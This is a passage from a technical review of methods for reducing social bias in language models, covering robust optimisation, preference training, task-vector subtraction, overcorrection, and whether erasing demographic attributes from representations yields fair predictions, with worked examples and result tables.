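Ordinary training minimises an average, so a model can do badly on a small part of its data at little cost. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. With $L_g$ for the average loss in group $g$ and $n_g/n$ for that group's share of the data, the two objectives are

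$$\min_\theta \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}L_g(\theta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\theta\,\max_g\,L_g(\theta).$$

Suppose that half the sentences in a batch are about gender, with a loss of 1.0; 30% are about race, with a loss of 1.5; and 20% are about religion, with a loss of 2.4. The average loss is 1.43, and religion has a weight of 0.2 in it. Under DRO, religion has a weight of 1 and the other two groups have a weight of 0 until religion's loss drops below that of another group.

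RobustDebias, the method of Gandhi and colleagues, applies this idea to fine-tuning BERT and three similar encoders. In the simpler variants, a group is a type of bias, so all sentences about gender belong together, whether they concern women or men. RobustDebias itself trains a small additional network to sort the sentences' vectors into groups of its own, with extra weight on sentences from the rarer bias types. It then takes the six largest losses within each group. The paper does not make clear whether the method then keeps only the worst group, as in the equations for the method it builds on, or averages over all groups, as in the description of RobustDebias.

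The model was trained to predict a masked group word, such as "dads", in 157,076 template sentences about gender, race and religion. The table gives BERT's results on StereoSet.

| Losses that count in training | Stereotype score (ideal 50) | Language modelling score (ideal 100) |
|---|---|---|
| All, averaged (ordinary fine-tuning) | 59.2 | 83.8 |
| Plain group DRO, by bias type | 59.8 | 84.7 |
| Largest in the batch, ignoring groups | 65.9 | 83.3 |
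| Largest within bias types | 55.7 | 87.9 |
| Largest within learned groups | 53.3 | 85.8 |
| RobustDebias | 52.3 | 85.4 |

Concentrating on hard sentences made BERT more stereotyped when the method ignored groups and less stereotyped when it took them into account. Plain group DRO made no real difference to BERT. The formula printed for it reduces to the ordinary average loss, because it multiplies each group's average loss by the group's share of the batch. The code must have done something else, since the same variant lowered the stereotype score of RoBERTa, another encoder, from 65.1 to 58.6.

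The method never compares women with men, so it is unclear why it reduces stereotypes. The sentences with the largest losses may be those in which the model assigns the group word the lowest probability, so that extra training on them makes unexpected combinations more probable. The experiments do not isolate this effect. The last point of improvement over the learned groups is also uncertain, because the paper reports in one place that each model was trained once and in another that the results average five runs.

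### Training on pairs of answers

Adjusting word probabilities is a poor way to control a model that writes paragraphs, so researchers collect prompts with a better and a worse answer. In one of Allam's prompts, the model must fill a blank with "he" or "she" in a sentence about a nurse. The better answer is that the gender cannot be determined, and the worse one is "she", with the explanation that nurses are usually women.

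*Supervised fine-tuning* uses only the better answer $y_w$ and minimises $-\log \pi(y_w\mid x)$, where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer $y$ given the prompt $x$. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) points out that this objective never contrasts wanted with unwanted behaviour. If the better and worse answers share most of their words, training may make both more likely.

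*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses the worse answer $y_l$ as well. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

averaged over the pairs. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the original.

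Suppose the original model gives the neutral answer a log probability of −20 and the stereotyped one −15, so the stereotyped answer is about 150 times as likely. At the start of training, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training changes the two log probabilities to −18 and −19, the first rises by 2 and the second falls by 4, so the bracket is 6. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls to 0.44. The neutral answer is now 2.7 times as likely as the stereotyped one.

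The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so a model can overfit to a small set of pairs. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic function with a squared error, which is smallest when the bracket equals $1/(2\beta)$. Allam tried several variants on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model with no previous training on human preferences, using about 1,100 prompts. IPO with $\beta=0.01$ did best, raising accuracy on BBQ from 50% to 65%. That setting puts the target at 50, which is so high that it can hardly have limited the gap's growth. Allam writes that the model improved on every benchmark, but the toxicity of its open-ended writing about race and religion increased.

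DPO trains a model on existing answers. *Self-Debias* (2026) uses pairs in which the model's biased response is followed by a correction, so that the model learns to correct its own reasoning. *Reinforcement learning* instead uses answers that the model generates during training, which a separate *reward model* scores. In the older algorithm, PPO, a third network called a critic predicts the score, and training reinforces answers that score higher than predicted.

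Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *BiasGRPO*, argue that critics do badly here because bias has no single right answer. They use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the critic, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards $r_i$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the rest less likely. If four answers have rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, subtracting the mean (0.35) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.15) gives $A_i$ values of −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. The best of four bad answers still gets reinforced, so the model can learn even from prompts that nearly always produce biased answers. However, dividing by the standard deviation means that rewards of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06 produce the same four values, so differences that are only noise in the reward model count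 as much as real ones.

On Phi-2, GRPO beat DPO and PPO on every measure of bias. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2, all three algorithms made the model worse on BBQ. The researchers suspect that too few training prompts resembled BBQ's questions. The Phi-2 result on BBQ is also weaker evidence because they trained their reward model partly on BBQ sentences, which other language models had ranked by bias.

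### Subtracting bias from the weights

Some methods edit the model's weights after training. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defined a *task vector* as the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the original. Adding the vector gives the original model the new skill, and subtracting it takes the skill away. To use this against bias, one deliberately trains a biased model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the recipe as

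$$\theta_{\text{debiased}}=\theta_{\text{pre}}-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{biased}}-\theta_{\text{pre}}).$$

*Bias Vector* (Shirafuji, Takenaka and Taguchi, 2024) trains a language model on stereotyped sentences, measures how much each weight changes, and subtracts $\alpha$ times that change from the original weight. If a weight rises from 1.0 to 1.4 during this training, $\alpha=0.5$ sets it to 0.8. The subtraction improved SEAT scores, but very large values of $\alpha$ damaged performance on GLUE.

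This method doesn't fit cleanly into either family. It changes the model's weights, and therefore the representation of every text, but doesn't edit the representation of a particular text. Its only training uses the ordinary loss on text chosen to be unfair, rather than a fairer loss. *BiasEdit* (2025) is closer to a mixture of the two families. It freezes the language model and trains small *editor networks* to produce changes to some of the model's weights, with a loss that equalises the probabilities of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

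Task vectors can also help groups on which a classifier does badly. In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2 on hate-speech data about each gender or racial group, then added all the resulting task vectors to the original model. Some groups did slightly better than with ordinary fine-tuning and others slightly worse, with no consistent pattern. A developer can trade accuracy against fairness without retraining, simply by changing the multiplier on the vectors.

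### Overcorrection

A model that assumes every nurse is a man is no fairer than one that assumes every nurse is a woman. Whether debiasing can replace one assumption with the other depends on where the training loss is lowest. With CDA, the loss is lowest when the model gives the pronouns equal probability, and the Jensen-Shannon loss is lowest when the predictions are identical. Allam's preferred answers are mostly neutral, so more training on them should make the model more neutral.

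In other set-ups, the loss is not lowest when the stereotype and its opposite are equally likely. The baseline that *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) calls CDA trains on StereoSet's anti-stereotyped sentences. In the nurse example, that would mean training on "he" alone, and the loss would be lowest when "he" had a probability of 1. DPO has the same problem if the preferred answer in each pair is the anti-stereotype. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) builds its StereoSet pairs this way to test reward models, so a model that gave the same score to the stereotype and its opposite would not get the highest result on the test.

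Subtracting a task vector can also go past neutrality and reverse the bias. Suppose the log odds of "she" over "he" after "nurse" are 2 in the original model and 3 in the biased one, and that they change linearly with the weights. Subtracting the vector from the original model once lowers the log odds to 1, subtracting it twice lowers them to 0, and subtracting it three times lowers them to -1, which makes "he" more likely than "she".

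| $\alpha$ | Log odds of "she" | Probability of "she" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −1 | 27% |

The right value of $\alpha$ here is 2, but the same $\alpha$ applies to every stereotype in the model, and another stereotype could need a different value.

Even a loss with the right target can overshoot on sentences outside the training set. After HEIMAT, the race score of CamemBERT, a French encoder, fell from 53.0 to 41.7 on the French version of CrowS-Pairs, ending up on the other side of 50 and further from it. The overall English score of TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, fell from 58.2 to 46.2. Lan and colleagues describe the shift towards anti-stereotypes as expected and beneficial. That is defensible for TinyBERT, which ended up closer to 50, but not for CamemBERT on race. Prompts can have the same effect without training. In *Bias after Prompting*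 (2025), anti-stereotypical examples often reversed the direction of bias in Llama 3 8B.

Some researchers would not count it as a failure when a model favors anti-stereotyped choices. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which tests methods for making models unlearn things, treats a higher rate of these choices as less bias, with no upper limit.

Overcorrection is hard to judge with the usual benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, because they measure how often a model prefers the stereotype but not how strongly. A model that assigns 51% to the anti-stereotype and 49% to the stereotype in every pair scores 0, which looks like extreme overcorrection. A model that assigns 99% to the stereotype in half the pairs and 99% to the anti-stereotype in the other half gets a perfect 50. *BiasEdit*'s training objective avoids this problem by penalising the gap within each pair, so gaps in opposite directions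 cannot cancel out.

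## Does removing the attribute make predictions fair?

Most people who remove gender or dialect from a vector want fairer predictions, and they assume that removing the attribute will produce them. *Privacy for Fairness* (2024) states explicitly that representations independent of gender cannot introduce gender bias into later models. The idea goes back to a 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues, who hoped to clean the data once and then use it "in a blackbox fashion to turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier". Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) quote that promise in *Impossibility results for fair representations* and argue that it is impossible to keep.

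### What independence guarantees

Suppose the vector $h$ is independent of the attribute $z$, so that every possible vector is equally common in each group, and suppose the classifier uses nothing except $h$. Then its predictions satisfy demographic parity:

$$P(\hat y=c\mid z=g)=\sum_h P(\hat y=c\mid h)\,P(h\mid z=g)=\sum_h P(\hat y=c\mid h)\,P(h)=P(\hat y=c).$$

The first step sums over the possible vectors (or integrates, if they are continuous), and the second uses the independence. The result no longer contains $g$, so it is the same for every group. This holds for any classifier, even one designed to discriminate.

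Real vectors are never perfectly independent of the attribute, but a similar bound covers small amounts of leakage. Take two groups of equal size, A and B, and a yes-or-no prediction. The prediction can itself serve as a probe that guesses A after every "yes" and B after every "no". The accuracy of this probe is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big[P(\text{yes}\mid A)-P(\text{yes}\mid B)\big].$$

If no probe can exceed an accuracy of $L$, the two selection rates therefore differ by at most $2L-1$. A maximum accuracy of 54% allows a gap of up to 8 percentage points, and a maximum of 88% allows a gap of up to 76. High leakage allows unfair predictions but does not guarantee them.

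Linear erasure gives a weaker guarantee. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, proved the same bound for linear classifiers with two classes, if no linear probe's accuracy rises much above chance. LEACE meets a looser condition, on the probe's loss, under which a linear classifier with more than two classes can recover the attribute completely. In the earlier XOR example, a four-class linear classifier can assign each of the four points its own class, so the predicted class always identifies the group.

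Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this effect in BERT vectors of biographies after applying RLACE. When they deliberately trained a classifier to reveal gender, four to eight labels were enough to recover nearly all of it. Ordinary classifiers trained to distinguish two occupations revealed far less, so the effect seems to matter more against an adversary than in everyday use.

### Why equal opportunity does not follow

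Most of the experiments measure equal opportunity, which the derivation above does not cover. Suppose 60 of the 100 people in group A and 30 of the 100 people in group B are qualified for a job. Each person's vector holds only their rank within their own group, and every qualified person ranks above every unqualified one. The ranks run from 1 to 100 in both groups, so the vector is independent of the group. An employer selects everyone ranked 45 or better.

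| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 60 | 30 |
| Selected | 45 | 45 |
| Qualified and selected | 45 | 30 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 45% |
| True positive rate | 0.75 | 1 |

Demographic parity holds exactly, yet the employer rejects one in four qualified people in group A and none in group B. Accuracy is 85% in both groups, but all 15 errors in A are rejections of qualified people, while all 15 in B are acceptances of unqualified people. The true positive rates become equal only if the employer selects at least the top 60 from each group, including at least 30 unqualified people from group B.

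As in the earlier example of the surgeons, demographic parity forces mistakes. With a common selection rate $s$, the error rate is at least $|s-0.6|$ in group A and at least $|s-0.3|$ in group B, so the two add up to at least 0.3. Bias in Bios has the same problem. By the counts in Shen and colleagues' *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, 9.4% of the women and 0.8% of the men in the training set are nurses. A classifier working from vectors that contain no information about gender would have to predict "nurse" for the same share of women as of men.

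Equal opportunity can also fail when the groups have the same share of positive cases. Suppose half the tweets in each dialect are happy and a classifier labels half of each dialect's tweets "happy", but 90% of those labels are right for one dialect and 70% for the other. Demographic parity holds, but the true positive rates differ, at 0.9 and 0.7.

Equal opportunity follows instead from independence between the representation and the attribute within each class. The derivation is the same, except that every probability is conditioned on the true label. For linear erasure, He and colleagues showed that requiring independence both overall and within each class can destroy the task signal when the label is more common in one group.

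### Leakage and fairness in eight models

Shen and colleagues tested the assumption on Moji and Bias in Bios. They compared ordinary training with seven debiasing methods, using the same frozen encoders and averaging five runs of each model. Their leakage probe was a small neural network applied to the last hidden layer. All figures are percentages, and fairness is one minus the TPR gap.

| Model | Moji accuracy | Moji fairness | Moji leakage | Bios accuracy | Bios fairness | Bios leakage |
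|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 | 61.2 | 87.9 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
| INLP | 73.3 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 97.6 |
| Adversarial training | 75.6 | 90.4 | 78.8 | 81.9 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| FairBatch | 75.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 82.2 | 89.5 | 98.0 |
| EO-GLB | 75.2 | 90.1 | 85.7 | 81.7 | 88.4 | 97.2 |
| Gated model | 76.2 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 83.7 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| Contrastive, parity | 75.8 | 88.1 | 54.2 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 76.3 |
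| Contrastive, equal opportunity | 74.1 | 84.1 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |

FairBatch, which resamples the training data, raised fairness on Moji by 29 points without changing leakage. The gated model takes the attribute as an input, so the attribute can always be recovered from its vectors, yet it was among the fairest models on both datasets. The parity contrastive loss, which mixes the groups' vectors, had by far the lowest leakage, but it was slightly less fair than the best methods on Moji and no fairer than ordinary training on the biographies.

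Cleaner representations did not reliably produce fairer predictions. The correlation between the two was 0.072 on Moji and −0.222 on the biographies.

Trying to remove the attribute can still improve fairness. Every method in the table raised fairness on Moji, including those aimed at the vectors. Adversarial training, which targets leakage, did about as well as FairBatch on Moji and slightly better on the biographies. But it left much of the attribute information in place, so full removal cannot explain its success. More recently, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that its erasure method achieves a better trade-off between fairness and usefulness than competing methods on dialect tweets, under both demographic parity and the TPR gap.

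The contrastive losses may have done badly on the biographies because 28 occupations are too many for them. Shen and colleagues tested this by cutting the dataset to two, four, six and eight occupations. With two occupations, the contrastive methods offered one of the best balances of accuracy and fairness, but with eight they offered the worst.

As the two test sets would suggest, all seven methods raised accuracy on Moji, by 1.0 to 3.9 points, but on the biographies only the gated model did, and that model is allowed to use gender. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this contrast in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. If ordinary training encodes the attribute only where it helps to predict the label, removing it can avoid lowering accuracy only when the test data lack the bias of the training data, as Moji's test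 set does. The proof assumes an ideal learner. A frozen encoder such as DeepMoji also contains demographic information that doesn't help with the task, and deleting that information need not lower accuracy.

### How a classifier can leak the attribute and still be fair

A probe and a classifier's final layer use the same vector for different purposes. Suppose a tweet's vector has two coordinates, the first for mood and the second for dialect. A probe can identify the dialect every time from the second coordinate. A final layer with weights (1, 0) ignores that coordinate, and if the mood coordinate is equally reliable in both dialects, the predictions satisfy equal opportunity. With weights (1, 0.5), the same vector produces scores that depend on dialect. FairBatch and the equal-opportunity losses push training towards the first set of weights, but they do not penalize the dialect information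 in the second coordinate.

INLP targets linear information, the kind the final layer uses, while the network that measures leakage can also detect nonlinear information. This would explain how INLP cut the TPR gap on Moji from 0.388 to 0.144 while leakage fell by about one point.

The gated model can use the attribute to correct a bias. If the mood coordinate is 0.2 too high for one dialect and 0.2 too low for the other, a classifier that can tell the dialects apart can subtract the error.

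Some leakage is unavoidable in a good classifier. In the training set of biographies, using only a person's true occupation to guess the more common gender in it would be right 62.7% of the time, compared with 53.9% for always guessing "male". A perfect occupation classifier therefore leaks gender, even though its TPR gap is zero.

Current chat models can also treat groups almost equally while their vectors still encode the attribute. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with typically Black names and 27.27% of those with typically White names, and only 22 pairs received different decisions. The average difference between the model's vectors for the two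 groups grew from layer to layer, then almost vanished in the last one.

The hidden difference can affect decisions if someone amplifies it. When the researchers multiplied it by 40 and added it to the middle layers for 32 approved applicants with White-associated names, nearly all the approvals became denials. Shifting the vectors in the opposite direction for applicants with Black-associated names changed very little. This was a drastic intervention, since it increased the difference from about 1% of the size of the vectors to about 40%. As a control, the researchers used differences between names from the same racial group. These flipped far fewer decisions, but they were also much smaller to begin with. The approval rates suggest that the model doesn't normally use the information.

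Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tried to separate Gemma 2's ability to recognise a group from its tendency to stereotype that group. When they switched off internal features that contributed to matching names with races, the model's racial skew in assigning professions fell by 34.2%, while its accuracy at recognising the race associated with a name fell by only 2.1%. But another way of selecting the features increased the skew by over 95%.

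All of this depends on a later step that can ignore part of the vector. Clustering has no such step, because it groups people by the distances between whole vectors. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) argues that when a protected attribute is one of the main ways vectors differ, the results of such methods reflect it. A recruiter who clustered CVs could get a cluster of women without training a classifier.

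### How much weight the comparison can bear

Leakage figures are lower bounds, since a better probe might find more. Shen and colleagues tested nine probe designs on the ordinary model. A linear probe identified dialect 84.8% of the time and the nonlinear ones between 87.0% and 87.9%, so the design made little difference. The team did not repeat the test on the debiased models, where the attribute may be better hidden.

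This caveat doesn't weaken their claim that a leaky model can be fair, which rests on high leakage figures that a stronger probe could only raise. Their claim that a clean model can be unfair is much weaker, because it rests on low figures and a stronger probe might find more leakage. Even in the cleanest model of the biographies, the probe recovered gender 76.3% of the time, so the model was not clean enough for the independence derivation to apply.

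Even the 54.2% on Moji may be too low. The paper's appendix implies that the probes were trained on the same tweets as the classifiers, and in those tweets mood predicts dialect 80% of the time. If the vectors separated the moods well, a probe could learn to guess dialect from mood. It would then fail on the balanced test tweets, and the vectors would seem to hold less information about dialect than they did.

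The correlations deserve less weight than the table. To calculate them, the researchers sorted the models into five groups of related methods, fitted a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution to the runs, and drew 20,000 random points for each group. The resulting 100,000 points contain no more evidence than the 40 training runs behind them, which cover only eight methods. Correlating the table's eight averages instead gives about 0.10 for Moji and −0.58 for the biographies. With so few methods, neither correlation differs reliably from zero, and the size of the change from the reported values shows how much the result depends on the calculation.

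A correlation across methods also doesn't show what happens when one method removes more of the attribute. Shen and colleagues chose each model's settings for accuracy and fairness on the development data, not for low leakage, so other settings might have produced vectors that leak less. They kept the large encoders frozen, and both attributes had only two values. These limits don't undermine the main finding, because a few clear counterexamples are enough to support it, and the gated model is one on both datasets.

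### Fairness that disappears when someone retrains the final layer

If an encoder contains a lot of gender information, putting a fair final layer on top of it protects only the people who use that layer. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on different versions of the biographies, froze the encoder, and trained a new final layer on the original, skewed data.

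They measured bias as the correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women. They used *compression* to measure how easily a probe could extract gender. This is the number of bits needed to transmit everyone's gender without the vectors, divided by the number needed with them, so a higher figure means gender is easier to extract.

| Data used for fine-tuning | Compression | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
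|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Downsampled to balance gender | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Oversampled to balance gender | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Most of the bias came back when the researchers replaced the final layer of the model trained on downsampled data, even though downsampling had looked like the best method. They call this kind of debiasing superficial. In a separate test, they trained a classifier on downsampled data without changing RoBERTa, and the correlation was only 0.15, so the final layer can produce most of the improvement by itself.

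Orgad and colleagues recommend compression as a warning sign. Compression explained 5% of the variation in this bias measure before retraining and 30% after. In a second task, working out which words refer to the same person, compression explained 82% of the variation in the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences even before retraining. But their own table gives a reason for caution, because removing gendered words made gender much harder to extract than downsampling did, yet the two models were almost equally biased after retraining.

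### Objectives that make shortcuts easier to extract

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* that training a model not to rely on a shortcut can make that shortcut easier to extract from its vectors. They studied *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the usual datasets, when two sentences share most of their words, one tends to follow from the other, and words such as "nobody" tend to signal a contradiction. A model can score well by learning these patterns but then fails on examples designed to break them.

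The remedies they tested first use a weak model to find the examples that a shortcut can solve. One of them, debiased focal loss, multiplies the main model's loss on each example by

$$(1-p_b)^{\gamma},$$

where $p_b$ is the probability that the weak model gives to the right answer. With $\gamma=2$, an example on which the weak model is 90% sure of the right answer gets a weight of 0.01, and one on which it gives the right answer only 30% gets 0.49. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the shortcut doesn't solve.

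For one shortcut, where the second sentence is a subsequence of the first, ordinary BERT correctly answered 6.5% of the examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The best version of focal loss raised this to 57.6%. Although this model relied on the shortcut less, a probe could extract the shortcut from it more easily, with compression rising from 3.2 to 4.7. Increasing $\gamma$ from 1 to 4 strengthened the debiasing and made the shortcut easier to extract.

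Robustness correlated positively with extractability in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, with coefficients from 0.29 to 0.76. In the seventh, the correlation was −0.26. Each coefficient is based on only six to eight models. Even among the positive cases there were exceptions. On one dataset, two methods improved the predictions while making the word-overlap shortcut slightly harder to extract.

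Mendelson and Belinkov's result may arise because a model has to detect a shortcut to avoid relying on it. The experiments don't test this explanation, and word overlap is a real property of the sentences that a good model may need to represent. The shortcuts are also artefacts of how people built the datasets, and none involves a social group. For gender, Orgad and colleagues found that oversampling made it easier to extract, while removing gendered words made it harder. Mendelson and Belinkov's result is a reason to measure leakage after changing an objective, but it doesn't show that fairer training generally makes demographic information more accessible.

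### Privacy and reuse

Privacy is a reason to remove an attribute regardless of the effect on predictions. For example, a company that shares vectors of its customers' messages may not want the recipient to learn the customers' race or gender. The gated model is the worst in the table for this purpose, and the parity contrastive loss is the best. It also matters much more for privacy that leakage is a lower bound, because *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that a recipient with a more powerful model than the one used for cleaning may recover the attribute.

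Removing all information about gender from an output can make the output useless. Suppose every message is one of two kinds, and women write one kind more often than men do. Any output that differs between the two kinds carries some information about gender, so an output with no leakage must be the same for both. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) studies a general version of this problem and allows a small, fixed amount of leakage. On real text the trade-off is more gradual. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that removing a few dimensions can make gender or race much harder to recover, but that strong erasure often requires deleting a large part of the representation space and harms task performance.

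The other argument for clean vectors is that encoders are reused. Hundreds of teams may build on one released encoder, adding their own final layers for tasks its developers cannot foresee. Orgad and colleagues' retraining experiment shows the risk if the encoder still contains the bias. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) adds that cleaning the representation should help across many tasks only if the edited part actually drives the model's behaviour.

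Removing the attribute from an encoder can't guarantee fairness in tasks that nobody has specified. Lechner and colleagues proved that no fixed representation ensures demographic parity for every population unless the classifier gives everyone the same answer. Suppose a bank's representation sorts applicants into "strong" and "weak", and half of each group is strong in the data used to design it. At a new branch that uses the same representation, 80% of applicants from one group and 40% from the other are strong. A rule that lends only to strong applicants satisfies parity in the design data but violates it at the branch.

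They proved a similar result for *equalised odds*, which requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. Apart from trivial cases, no representation can both allow accurate predictions on two different tasks and guarantee that every classifier built on it satisfies equalised odds on both. This is a demanding standard because it covers even classifiers designed to discriminate. *Fair Representation* (2021), by contrast, shows that a representation can guarantee that several fairness criteria hold approximately for unknown tasks. The criteria can all hold exactly only when they don't conflict.

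*Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) trained representations with one label and then used them to predict others, on tabular data that included health records. The representations still performed well on labels closely related to the first. On a weakly related label in the health data, however, some representations trained to be fair produced a larger demographic parity gap than the baseline with no debiasing. A team that reuses a debiased encoder therefore has to measure fairness again on its own task.

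## The two families in pre-trained models, before and after fine-tuning

Developers often debias a language model before anyone has chosen a task for it. They edit its vectors, or train it further on altered text or with an altered loss, and hope that everyone who later fine-tunes the model will benefit. This can fail because the debiasing may do little to the model itself, or because fine-tuning may undo it.

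### Five techniques on four models

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) tested five techniques for reducing gender, racial and religious bias in three encoders (BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa) and one text generator, GPT-2. INLP and SentenceDebias edit vectors, while CDA and dropout change training. For CDA and dropout, each model was trained for 2,000 more steps on a tenth of English Wikipedia, either with demographic terms swapped in the text or with a changed dropout rate. The fifth technique, Self-Debias, changes only how the model chooses words.

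The table gives the average size of the SEAT association, for which 0 is ideal. SEAT measures associations in a model's vectors, which Self-Debias does not change, so Self-Debias has no score.

| Model and attribute | No debiasing | INLP | SentenceDebias | CDA | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 0.620 | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.722 | 0.765 |
| BERT, race | 0.620 | 0.639 | 0.612 | 0.569 | 0.554 |
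| BERT, religion | 0.492 | 0.460 | 0.439 | 0.339 | 0.377 |
| GPT-2, gender | 0.113 | 0.119 | 0.251 | 0.480 | 0.476 |
| GPT-2, race | 0.448 | 0.447 | 0.421 | 0.139 | 0.162 |
| GPT-2, religion | 0.376 | 0.375 | 0.547 | 0.138 | 0.134 |

For gender in BERT, INLP cut the association by two thirds, while CDA and dropout increased it. For race in GPT-2, CDA cut the association by more than two thirds, while INLP had no effect. If a developer tested only one of these cases, the choice of case would determine whether they edited vectors with INLP or retrained with CDA.

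The other two encoders follow this pattern only partly. Editing the vectors worked better than retraining for gender in both. But in RoBERTa, SentenceDebias did best for race, reducing the association from 0.307 to 0.273, and every technique increased the association for religion.

Meade and colleagues suggest that INLP and SentenceDebias do well on gender because they try to remove all gender information. This doesn't explain their weak results on race, which may be partly due to the word lists. The gender list has 57 pairs, while the race list has six triples, such as "black, white, asian" and "africa, america, china". The researchers searched Wikipedia for these words to find INLP's training sentences, so a sentence about a black car could count as a sentence about race. INLP may therefore have removed information about colours and continents. INLP also ran for fewer rounds in GPT-2, where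 the researchers trained 10 probes instead of 80 because larger numbers made the model unstable.

The results for CDA and dropout in GPT-2 are within 0.025 of each other for all three attributes, even though CDA swaps words for one attribute at a time and dropout doesn't target any attribute. Both methods involve extra training on Wikipedia, which may have caused most of the change. The survey reports no model that received the extra training alone, so its results cannot rule this out. GPT-2's large improvement on race is therefore weak evidence for CDA in particular.

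### Other benchmarks give other winners

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, where a score of 50 is ideal, can rank the same models differently. Meade and colleagues changed the original CrowS-Pairs scoring to compare the probabilities of the words that differ between the two sentences in each pair.

| Technique | BERT, gender, StereoSet | BERT, gender, CrowS-Pairs | GPT-2, race, StereoSet | GPT-2, race, CrowS-Pairs |
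|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 59.7 |
| INLP | 57.3 | 51.2 | 59.0 | 59.7 |
| SentenceDebias | 59.4 | 52.3 | 56.4 | 55.4 |
| CDA | 59.6 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 60.7 |
| Dropout | 60.7 | 55.3 | 57.5 | 60.5 |
| Self-Debias | 59.3 | 52.3 | 57.3 | 53.3 |

INLP's lead for gender in BERT holds on all three benchmarks, but CDA's lead for race in GPT-2 does not, since SentenceDebias did better on StereoSet and CDA made the model slightly more stereotyped on CrowS-Pairs. The evidence for retraining is stronger for race in BERT, where CDA lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 62.3 to 56.7, while INLP raised it to 68.0.

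Some of these changes are probably noise. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 examples about religion, so each one counts for almost a full point, and the standard error of a score near 50 is about 5 points. On those examples, SentenceDebias moved GPT-2's score from 62.9 to 35.2, which is further from 50 than before.

### Less biased or merely worse

A model that chose at random would get the ideal StereoSet score of 50, so a debiasing method can improve the score by damaging the model. Meade and colleagues checked for damage with *perplexity*, the exponential of a model's average loss per word on ordinary text, where lower is better. SentenceDebias gave GPT-2 its best StereoSet score for gender, 56.1, but more than doubled its perplexity, from 30.2 to 65.5. INLP raised GPT-2's perplexity to 42.5 and CDA raised it to 35.3. In BERT, INLP raised perplexity from 4.5 to 6.2, while CDA and dropout lowered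 it slightly, perhaps because the test text, like their training text, came from Wikipedia.

StereoSet's language modelling score can be used to estimate roughly how much of an improvement in the stereotype score comes from damage to the model. After CDA for gender, ALBERT's language modelling score fell from 89.8 to 77.1, as it would if the model answered 32% of the items at random and the rest as before. Those random answers would also lower its stereotype score from 59.9 to 56.8 without any debiasing. The actual stereotype score was 55.9, so damage could account for about three quarters of the improvement. For SentenceDebias in GPT-2, the same calculation predicts a fall in the stereotype score from 62.7 to only 61.5, but the observed score was 56.1. By this estimate, most of that improvement was real, even though the model had become much worse at predicting text.

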